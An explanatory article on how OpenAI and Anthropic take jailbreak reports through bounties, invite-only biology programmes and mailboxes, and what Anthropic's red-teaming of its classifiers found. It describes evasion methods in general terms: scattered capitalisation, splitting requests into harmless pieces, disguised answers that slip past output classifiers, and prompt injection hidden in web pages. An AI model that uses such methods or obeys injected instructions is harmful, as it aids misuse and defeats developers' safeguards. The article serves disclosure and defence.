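# Bug bounties and private reporting channels for jailbreaks at AI developers

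## What is a jailbreak, and how are software flaws normally reported?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get help that its safeguards are meant to block. Companies that develop the leading models want to learn of jailbreaks before anyone misuses them, so they have set up reporting addresses and forms that anyone can use, as well as bug bounties, which are programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. Much of this reporting is private, so the public may hear little about it. Most of these practices come from software security, where researchers and manufacturers have argued for decades about who should learn of a flaw, and when.

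### The safeguards around a model

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, and developers usually combine several. In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making chemical weapons. Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check the user's request or the model's answer and block those they classify as harmful. Developers also monitor accounts, which is a slower process. They look for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them, and adjust the classifiers if they find a hole.

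*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built the middle layer. Anthropic started from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated many sample requests and answers for each kind, some in other languages and some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained the classifiers on these samples and on a separate set of harmless requests, which kept them from blocking too much. Anthropic tested the classifiers on only one model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reported that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. The increase in refusals, measured in a sample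 of 5,000 conversations, was too small to distinguish from chance.

Odd capitalisation is a harmless example of a jailbreak. Suppose a model refuses a request in ordinary spelling, and the user retypes it wItH cApItAlS sCaTtErEd LiKe ThIs. The model can still read the request, but the text no longer looks much like the examples on which the model learned to refuse. If the model now answers, the user has a jailbreak. But this trick only gets past refusal training. A classifier may still detect the request or block the answer, and a hundred failed attempts will appear in the account's record. A jailbreak has to get past all of these layers to be useful to a determined attacker.

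Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Each bounty's rules set how wide that range must be. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and defined "universal" as getting the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The list had ten questions in the bounty Anthropic described in February 2025 and eight in a public trial the same month.

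Developers fear universal jailbreaks most. Anthropic says the consequences could spread over many harmful areas at once, and it singled out cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Presumably this is because someone who wants to build a weapon has many questions, and a narrow jailbreak may answer only one of them. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker doesn't have to find a new trick for each question, and anyone else who gets hold of it can use it too.

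### From private report to public notice

People who find flaws in ordinary software usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the product's maker (the "vendor") first and publish later, typically after a fix or a deadline. This is meant to reduce attackers' advantage while the flaw is being repaired, according to *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. The guide is from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and vendors.

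A researcher who finds that a malformed image lets an attacker run code on a phone first reports it privately to the vendor, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. If nobody answers, or if several vendors have the same flaw, she can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor's analysts then triage the report. They check that the flaw is real, since some reports are too vague to act on and others describe a known problem, and rank it against everything else in the queue. Engineers write and test a patch, and the researcher may confirm that it works. Ideally, the researcher and the vendor tell the public only after that. Phones remain vulnerable until their owners install the patch, which is why CERT/CC counts deployment as a separate phase.

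A vendor that faces no deadline can put off the repair. Members of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade before the team existed. Many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team now gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor ships a fix in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days later, so that users have time to install the fix; if not, it publishes them on day 90. A vendor can get an extension if it commits to a fix within a further 14 days. The limit drops to seven days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If the vendor declines to fix the flaw, Project Zero opens the report to the public. Between 2015, when the extension became available, and July 2025, vendors fixed 96.9% of 1,927 flaws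 on time, by the team's count.

Other organisations typically give vendors between 45 and 120 days. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists, sooner if the threat is serious and later if the fix requires changing an established standard. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, cut its limit from 180 days to 120, which helped reduce the time vendors took, according to its *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches*. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, another security firm, also sets a limit of 120 days, with no extensions, and allows seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

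Some information about a flaw can be made public during that period. Willis (2025) announced that, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date when the 90 days run out, but no technical detail. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists these reports. Its entries for autumn 2026 include a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in eight days and six flaws that were past their deadline and still open on 3 November, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

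Once a flaw is public, people need a common name for it, or two security teams may discuss the same flaw without noticing. That name is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2020-5229. An international programme authorises organisations to assign these identifiers, and very often the assigner is the vendor itself. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require the assigner to publish a record within 72 hours of disclosing an identifier. The record must include at least one affected product, the type or cause of the weakness, a description and public references. The same rules bar assigners from giving an identifier to a flaw that nobody intends to disclose.

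A bug bounty adds payment and conditions to this procedure. Payment was once contentious. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* recalls a campaign called "No More Free Bugs", in which three well-known researchers protested against repairing vendors' products for nothing, and credits outside buyers such as the Zero Day Initiative with making payment more acceptable. TechTarget distinguishes these buyers, which purchase flaws from researchers and pass them to vendors, from platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which vendors hire to run reward schemes. Anthropic has run its jailbreak bounties through HackerOne. Whoever pays can also set terms, including limits on what the finder may publish, and some researchers refuse them. VulnCheck, for example, will not take part in a disclosure programme that prohibits public disclosure.

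### Advisories and postmortems

The public normally learns of a software flaw from a security advisory, a short notice that names the flaw, its severity and its fix. Most of its readers are administrators who want to know whether they have the affected product and what to install. The international standard *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (ISO/IEC, 2018) lists sixteen elements an advisory can include.

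Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to resolve it, the root causes, and the follow-up work that should prevent a repeat. Google's engineers write theirs "blamelessly", which means the writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, and looks for the conditions that led to their mistakes. The practice comes from healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill people, and is meant to keep staff from hiding problems for fear of punishment. Google says it shares postmortems as widely inside the company as is useful. Some companies also publish theirs, and outsiders can learn only from the published ones.

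Google's *Example Postmortem* shows how much more detail a postmortem gives than an advisory. In its fictional case, a search service for Shakespeare's works goes down for 66 minutes and loses an estimated 1.21 billion queries, which an advisory would cover in a few lines. The postmortem separates the root cause (a slow leak of resources whenever someone searched for a word not found in Shakespeare's known works) from the trigger (a newly found sonnet containing such a word, and a rush of people looking for it). It also has a minute-by-minute timeline, in which the engineers record that one of their calculations was off by a factor of ten, and a heading for where they got lucky.

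The table sets the sixteen elements of the ISO/IEC advisory beside the fields of Google's template.

| What a reader wants to know | Security advisory | Postmortem |
|---|---|---|
| Which case is this? | Identifiers; title; date and time; revision history | Title and incident number; date; authors; status |
| What happened? | Overview; description | Summary; trigger; root causes |
| Who or what did it touch, and how badly? | Affected products; impact; severity | Impact, in figures where possible |
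| Who or what found it? | Credit | Detection |
| What is the remedy? | Remediation | Resolution; action items, each with a type, an owner and a state of completion |
| In what order did things happen? | No field | Timeline |
| What did the organisation learn? | No field | What went well; what went wrong; where it got lucky |
| Where is there more? | References; contact information; intended audience; localisation (language versions); terms of use | Supporting information, such as logs and charts |

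### Where jailbreaks differ from software bugs

Jailbreaks often have no complete patch. An engineer can rewrite the faulty lines in an image decoder, and the advisory can name the version that fixes the flaw. Software patches sometimes fail, and the CVE Program has a rule for flaws that remain after an incomplete fix, but a partial fix is normal for a model. The developer can retrain the model or update a classifier, and the technique then works less often or only in altered form. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production, and warned that its own classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak.

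The same jailbreak technique may also work on several developers' models. Software has a similar problem when many products contain the same borrowed code. The repair can then start with the shared component, and the CVE Program's rules give one identifier to all the products that share the vulnerable code. Two developers' models can be vulnerable to the same kind of prompt without sharing any code, presumably because the companies train them by similar methods on similar text. Each company then has to deal with the technique in its own model, and a private report to one company does not reach the others unless somebody passes it on.

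Finally, people dispute whether a given output is a failure. They disagree about software flaws too, and the CVE Program expects this, but Google Project Zero reports that it and vendors rarely disagree even about how severe a flaw is. For a model, someone has to judge whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, and whether the technique or the user's own knowledge produced it. In Anthropic's 2025 public trial, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic ruled that one had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case, and two had neither. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules. The program advises against counting the ability to get around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.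 That phrase arguably fits a classifier. The program also forbids assigners from deciding a case solely on the basis that the product is AI, and tells those who are unsure to lean towards assigning an identifier.

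## Where can someone report a jailbreak?

Where to report a jailbreak at OpenAI or Anthropic depends mostly on what it unblocks. Both companies pay for universal jailbreaks that get a model to give dangerous help with biology, but only if the finder has joined a private programme and signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic also has a programme for jailbreaks that unblock help with cyberattacks. Almost all other jailbreak reports go to a web form or a mailbox, and neither company promises to pay for them. Both companies' public bug bounties exclude jailbreaks. Other developers' rules may differ.

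The table lists the two companies' channels as of early November 2026.

| Channel | Who can use it | Jailbreaks it covers | Payment for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Public | None, unless the prompt also affects the security of an OpenAI service | None |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | None as a rule; OpenAI considers some unlisted flaws case by case | None as a rule |
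| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Accepted applicants, under NDA | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000; less for partial success |
| OpenAI model behaviour form | Public | Any | None |
| Anthropic Bug Bounty | Public | None | None |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Accepted applicants, under NDA | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic programme for cyber jailbreaks | "Security researchers"; the announcement gives no entry rules | Cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | The announcement gives no figures |
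| Anthropic mailbox for model safety | Public | Any | None promised |

### OpenAI's three bounties

The oldest of the three is the Security Bug Bounty, which OpenAI runs on the platform Bugcrowd. It pays for flaws in OpenAI's software and systems, such as one that exposes other people's data. OpenAI excludes reports that concern only the content of prompts and answers, including jailbreaks, getting the model to explain how to do bad things, and getting it to write malicious code. It makes an exception for prompts with a verifiable effect on the security of an OpenAI service. For example, ChatGPT runs the code it writes inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of OpenAI's systems, and a prompt that got code to run outside the sandbox would presumably qualify.

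OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that can cause real harm but aren't security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents, AI systems that browse, send messages or run programs on a user's behalf. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT's agent to summarise a web page on which an attacker has hidden an instruction to forward the user's emails. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it by "prompt injection". OpenAI accepts reports of such attacks if they work at least half the time. It also accepts reports of agents doing other plausibly harmful things, answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI pays at most $7,500, for a severe, consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps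 for dealing with it.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks both use text to make a model do something it shouldn't. The user writes a jailbreak to get a harmful answer, whereas someone else writes a prompt injection and the user is its victim.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the Safety Bug Bounty, though its announcement could be clearer. It puts jailbreaks out of scope, then separately excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine. A reader could infer that a jailbreak with serious consequences is eligible. OpenAI also says that it may reward flaws outside its listed categories, case by case, if they open a direct path to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak might well open a direct path to harm, but it would rarely have a discrete fix, since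 the usual remedy is more training or a better classifier. This clause therefore probably helps few people who find one.

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only in private campaigns on harms it chooses. It gives biology as an example, and ran biology campaigns for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In July 2026, it made the latest biology campaign a permanent programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience. Since the end of July, the programme has covered GPT-5.6 but no longer covers GPT-5.5, so a technique that works only on the older model earns no reward.

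The changes that OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026 concern software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, measured at the middle of each range, rewards for flaws rated medium or above are now on average over four times what they were. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one can earn $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* repeats OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The finder would have earned $6,500 under the old scale and would earn $51,577 under the new one. That is slightly more than OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak on biology, which until November earned over seven times as much as the account takeover. Neither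 article mentions any change for jailbreaks, so their exclusion is probably still in force.

### Anthropic's four channels

Anthropic's security bounty has been public since May 2026. On 7 May, Anthropic closed an older, unpaid programme for reporting software flaws and redirected its users to the bounty. The bounty covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful answers or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Flaws in the software around a model also count, such as a way to skip the step where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks for the user's permission before it runs commands. But Anthropic warned in May that it would probably close new reports of this kind as duplicates while it worked on a broader fix.

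Anthropic asks people who find a jailbreak to email it to a mailbox called "modelbugbounty", with enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem. Despite the mailbox's name, the policy doesn't mention payment for these reports. In December 2025 Anthropic was still directing jailbreak reports to "usersafety", so older guides may list that address.

The paid route is the invite-only programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets a maximum reward of $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, which has to draw detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic shows only to participants. People can apply at any time and, once accepted, submit reports whenever they like. The programme aims partly to provide "one central legitimate channel" for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. But somebody who finds one on a forum has to apply before using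 the channel, and may still earn nothing, because Anthropic offers the money for novel techniques.

Anthropic launched its programme for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026, just after making Claude Fable 5 available again. A jailbreak report had led to the model's worldwide withdrawal in June. Anthropic invited security researchers to submit "potential cyber jailbreaks" in Fable 5 through HackerOne. It is unclear whether anyone can take part, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention an application, an NDA or a payment. In *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, a post on the blog El lado del mal, the security researcher Chema Alonso calls the programme a bug bounty, a term that normally implies payment, but he doesn't give any entry rules either. Alonso sees the programme as a sign that jailbreaks have become much more important, and he contrasts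 it with the ChatGPT bounty, which still excludes them. That is true of OpenAI's public bounty, but OpenAI had been privately offering money for biology jailbreaks since 2025.

Anthropic's announcement also describes which requests it wants Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block, which gives a fair idea of the jailbreaks the programme is meant to find. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block every request for ransomware or other malware, or for help sabotaging power and water systems. Until it has better ways to limit access to trusted people, it also wants them to block some tasks that both criminals and professional testers carry out, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic worries less about other requests, such as finding flaws that other available models can already find. It allows many of these but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.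 A technique that unblocks only these less worrying requests would probably be of little value to the programme.

These classifiers don't cover some kinds of misuse, including cheating in games and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic blocks some of it with separate classifiers and doesn't consider the rest harmful. Anthropic also publishes Claude's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, so it doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal it.

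### Why some jailbreaks earn money and most don't

OpenAI announced its first bug bounty in April 2023, when jailbreaks for ChatGPT were already circulating. It offered cash according to the severity of the flaw, but excluded jailbreaks from the start. In a passage TechTarget quoted at the time, OpenAI explained that safety problems in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that dealing with them often takes substantial research. It wanted people to report them through a form instead, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

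Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that, in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. That may be slightly too strong, since Anthropic wrote the same month that it already rewarded such findings through an invite-only programme. That August, it added a $15,000 offer for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it hadn't yet released. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version of its classifiers, tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry with a single prompt.

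The companies began to pay for the jailbreaks they feared most, but not for the rest. Anthropic's explanation is that its public bounty is for infrastructure and code. OpenAI has kept to its argument from 2023. In the Safety Bug Bounty rules, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI says that the aim is "to reward for bug fixes" and that it can't reward "requests for general product improvements".

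This argument is only partly convincing. Jailbreaks often lack a complete patch, but OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is no easier to fix than an ordinary one. OpenAI also accepts prompt injection reports in a public bounty, though prompt injection may not always have a discrete fix either.

The severity of the possible harm must explain much of the difference, and the work of judging reports may explain some of the rest. In the biology bounties, each company has a fixed set of questions and can check whether a technique gets them answered. If a company offered to pay for any jailbreak, its staff would have to decide for every report whether the answer was harmful and whether the technique was new. They might also have many reports to read. According to Clubic, the software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because of a growing number of unreliable reports,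 some of them produced with AI. A doubtful jailbreak is presumably even easier to produce than a doubtful software flaw.

### A jailbreak that no bounty covers

Suppose a researcher finds a way of phrasing requests that gets both ChatGPT and Claude to write convincing scam messages. It works nearly every time, but only for scams.

She starts with OpenAI. Its Security Bug Bounty doesn't cover her jailbreak, because the jailbreak doesn't affect the security of OpenAI's systems. She considers the Safety Bug Bounty, since scams directly harm people and OpenAI looks at unlisted flaws case by case, but she can't name a discrete fix. The private bounty covers only biology. That leaves the model behaviour form, and OpenAI pays nothing for reports submitted there. She still has some legal protection, because OpenAI extends its safe harbour (a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith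 within stated rules) to research on model issues.

OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them through "dedicated channels". Even an ordinary software flaw in ChatGPT might not get an identifier if it were on OpenAI's servers, because the company generally reserves identifiers for flaws in software it distributes.

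Anthropic's bounties don't cover her jailbreak either. The public bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the invite-only programme is for biological threats. The programme for cyber jailbreaks doesn't apply because Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware. If her technique had also produced ransomware, she could have submitted it to the cyber programme, but at OpenAI she would probably still have had to use the form.

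She therefore writes to the "modelbugbounty" mailbox. People who report a vulnerability through Anthropic's public bounty can expect an acknowledgement within three business days, and Anthropic says it will do its best to keep them informed. Anthropic doesn't say whether this applies to emails about jailbreaks. Its safe harbour is for people who research "vulnerabilities" under the bounty's policy, which puts jailbreaks out of scope, so she can't be sure that the safe harbour protects her.

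She now has two unpaid reports about the same technique, one with each company. Anthropic says in its bounty policy that it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. But if she suspects a third developer's model has the same weakness, she will have to find that company's channel and write the report again.

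## How do invite-only jailbreak bounties work, and what have they found?

In an invite-only jailbreak bounty, a developer gives selected people access to a protected model and a list of harmful questions, and pays them if one technique gets the model to answer the whole list. By January 2026, participants in Anthropic's bounties had found at least six universal jailbreaks, one of them in a contest open to everyone. All six worked on earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI has run similar bounties since July 2025 but doesn't seem to have published any results.

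### From application to payment

People apply to join Anthropic's programme by filling in a form. Anthropic doesn't list its current selection criteria, but in a 2024 round it chose people by their available time, ethical judgement, and experience of red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. It accepted 405 of 800 applicants, among them university professors and motivated beginners. When it opened another round in May 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it kept the programme invite-only so it could give participants timely feedback.

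If Anthropic accepts an applicant, she gets an invitation through HackerOne and signs an NDA. She may tell people that the programme exists and that she is in it, but she needs permission to reveal almost anything else.

Each participant gets free access to a "model alias", a separate name for the same model and classifiers that Anthropic's most advanced product runs on. Participants may use it only for authorised red-teaming. Anthropic used to hand out credits instead, and says it switched partly to prevent misuse. It excludes from its statistics anyone who had 5% or less of their requests blocked by the classifiers, because they may have joined for the free access.

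Anthropic shows invited participants its biological questions, which they must keep secret, and they look for one technique that gets the model to answer all of them. In recent rounds, Anthropic has supplied old questions for practice and asked participants to record how they developed each attack and how long it took.

To grade her answers, Anthropic needs to know how the model would have answered without safeguards. Anthropic says that in 2024, a version of the model trained only to be helpful answered each question, and a language model turned the key points of those answers into a grading rubric. Another model then compared each participant's answers with the rubric. Suppose the rubric for one question has 12 points, and the unprotected model's answers score 10 on average. The microbiologist's answer passes if it scores at least 5. An answer that covers the subject only in general terms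 would probably fail.

A participant's reward depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, up to $35,000. In rounds that Anthropic described in January 2026, the reward also depended on how many questions the participant got answered, and rose by 5% for each additional answer with at least 75% of the unprotected model's detail. Anthropic alone decides what counts, and it may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever participants submit.

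OpenAI's biology bounty has much the same steps, and accepted applicants join a bounty platform. The main difference is the task. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), participants had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer every question from a clean chat, meaning a new conversation that the user hasn't already steered. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added that the prompt must not trigger moderation. Anthropic instead asks for a "generalized technique", which seems to leave a little more room to adapt the wording to each question. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcements how it grades the answers.

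### How rewards and questions have changed

The table lists the known rounds, including Anthropic's open contest of February 2025.

| Start | Developer | What participants attacked | Questions | Highest reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $15,000 |
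| February 2025 | Anthropic (open to all) | Classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8, on chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then on Claude Opus 4 | Probably 8, on the same fields as in 2024 | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | 10, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 10, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
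| By January 2026 | Anthropic | Newer classifiers | 8, of which 4 were new | $35,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | 5, on biology | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | On biology; number not announced | $50,000 |

Anthropic has more than doubled its rewards since 2024. It has also shifted money towards universal jailbreaks by paying less for techniques that get the model to answer only some of the questions.

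OpenAI kept its top reward at $25,000 for a year. In both 2025 rounds it also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten questions answered with several different prompts, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) lists no such prize. The GPT-5.5 round had five questions for the same $25,000, which made the reward easier to win unless the new questions were harder. OpenAI still described its private campaigns as periodic in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), so until the permanent programme began, someone who found a biology jailbreak between campaigns had to wait for the next one to earn anything.

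OpenAI doesn't say in its announcements how many people took part in any round or whether anyone won. In July 2026, it doubled the reward without saying whether it had ever paid the old one. It may have done so because nobody had won and it wanted people to try harder, or because somebody had won and it decided such reports were worth more. Outsiders can't tell from the announcements how well the safeguards held up, though some findings may reach the public through a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and testing.

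### The 2024 test of a prototype

In 2024, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers over two months. Anthropic counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered at least three blocks. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail the unprotected model gave.

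The classifiers let some harmful information through. Nine reports answered more than six questions with at least half the detail the unprotected model gave. When Anthropic required as much detail as that model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. The result depended heavily on which questions Anthropic picked. At the half-detail standard, only four reports answered the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

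Anthropic usually says participants spent "over 3,000 hours". It estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against a survey of participants. Its central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic warns that the self-reports may have inflated these figures.

The prototype was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A classifier that refuses that much will also block many jailbreaks. Anthropic later trained a version that refused far less and did about as well in automated tests, but the 183 people never attacked that version.

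Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it was close to harmless, and others got answers that earned points just by being very long. Anthropic believes that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, and that participants attacked the grading because it was the weakest part of the system. This seems plausible, since Anthropic paid them for scores. But many of the 3,000 hours may therefore have gone into beating the grading, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

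One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that an error in the software around the classifier had let participants see up to 128 more tokens (somewhat under a hundred words) after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but which component failed makes no difference to someone who wants the information. Anthropic has since written that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks.

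Anthropic also tried to estimate how much partial success might help an attacker. It assumed that a weapon requires a number of steps and that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the rate its most successful participant achieved. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. Anthropic's own model also allows for partial answers, and Anthropic concluded from it that the safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude when there are many steps. Anthropic calls the model illustrative, and the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but an attacker who gets stuck on one step can try another jailbreak or look in a textbook.

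### The open contest of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to break a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by newer classifiers. The contest had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Anthropic offered no money for the first two days. On 5 February, it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

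Nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's challenge in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. One of them, a team of two, used the only universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another entry borderline universal because the technique needed substantial changes for some questions and the entrant had to feed in parts of the previous answer. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 because it decided to reward all four entrants.

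Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while somebody making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed any vulnerability it found.

The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. The company regraded the work of two people who had passed seven levels and failed the eighth, but the number of winners stayed at four.

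### What no successes among 183 people means

It is tempting to read the 2024 result as saying that a universal jailbreak was out of reach, but a small chance of success could easily have produced the same result. Suppose that each of the 183 people had the same chance *p* of finding one, and that their attempts were independent. The chance that all of them fail is then

(1 − *p*)^183.

If *p* were 5%, all 183 participants would fail in fewer than one in 10,000 such contests. If *p* were 1%, they would all fail about 16% of the time, so that result would not be surprising. The chance of 183 failures drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.6%, which makes 1.6% the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this limit at about 3/*n* when none of *n* people succeed, and 3/183 is also about 1.6%.

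That limit still allows for 16 universal jailbreaks per thousand people who try as hard as these did.

In the open contest, one of the 339 participants submitted a universal jailbreak, a rate of about 0.3%. This is well below the limit of 1.6%, so the two results are compatible. With only one success, the estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 0.01% to about 1.6%. These figures alone are not enough to tell which system was harder to break, even though only one contest had a winner.

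The two groups aren't quite comparable either. Anthropic reports 339 participants in the open contest, and its chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, so it probably counted only people who had got that far. In 2024 it counted anyone who had sent 15 requests and been blocked three times. The 2024 participants had up to two months, ten questions and, for most of the programme, one retry per report. In 2025 people had a week, eight questions and a grader they could use repeatedly. The 2025 contest also used newer classifiers, which probably refused much less.

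The assumption that every participant has the same chance of success is also doubtful. If only ten of the 183 had the skill to find a universal jailbreak, zero successes would put the 95% upper limit on a skilled attacker's chance of success at about 26%, because (1 − 0.26)^10 is roughly 5%. Anthropic doesn't say how many participants were experts.

The attempts also weren't necessarily independent. Everyone could read the same published techniques, so if these failed for one person, they would probably fail for most of the others. Once a new trick is known, many people can succeed around the same time. In the open contest, nobody won for five days, and then four entrants won within two days. Anthropic doesn't explain why. The winners may have needed that long, the prize money may have attracted more skilled people, or hints may have spread among the participants.

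### Later classifiers

Anthropic kept attacking its classifiers after the open contest and found two broad weaknesses. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put back together. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier checking only the answer did not flag it. Both kinds of attack exploited the use of separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's answer.

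These attacks also made the model less capable. Anthropic tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, but only 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers and receive bad advice. Anthropic isn't very reassured by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that reduces the model's capability less.

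Anthropic's first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. This increased the computation needed for the classifiers by half. Anthropic then added a small classifier that checks all traffic and passes only about 10% of it to the larger one. In the latest version, the first check is a "probe", a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces as it writes, which adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of requests.

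Bounty participants attacked each version. The table gives the results Anthropic published in January 2026. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to at least six of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The universal jailbreaks in the last column got answers with that level of detail to all eight.

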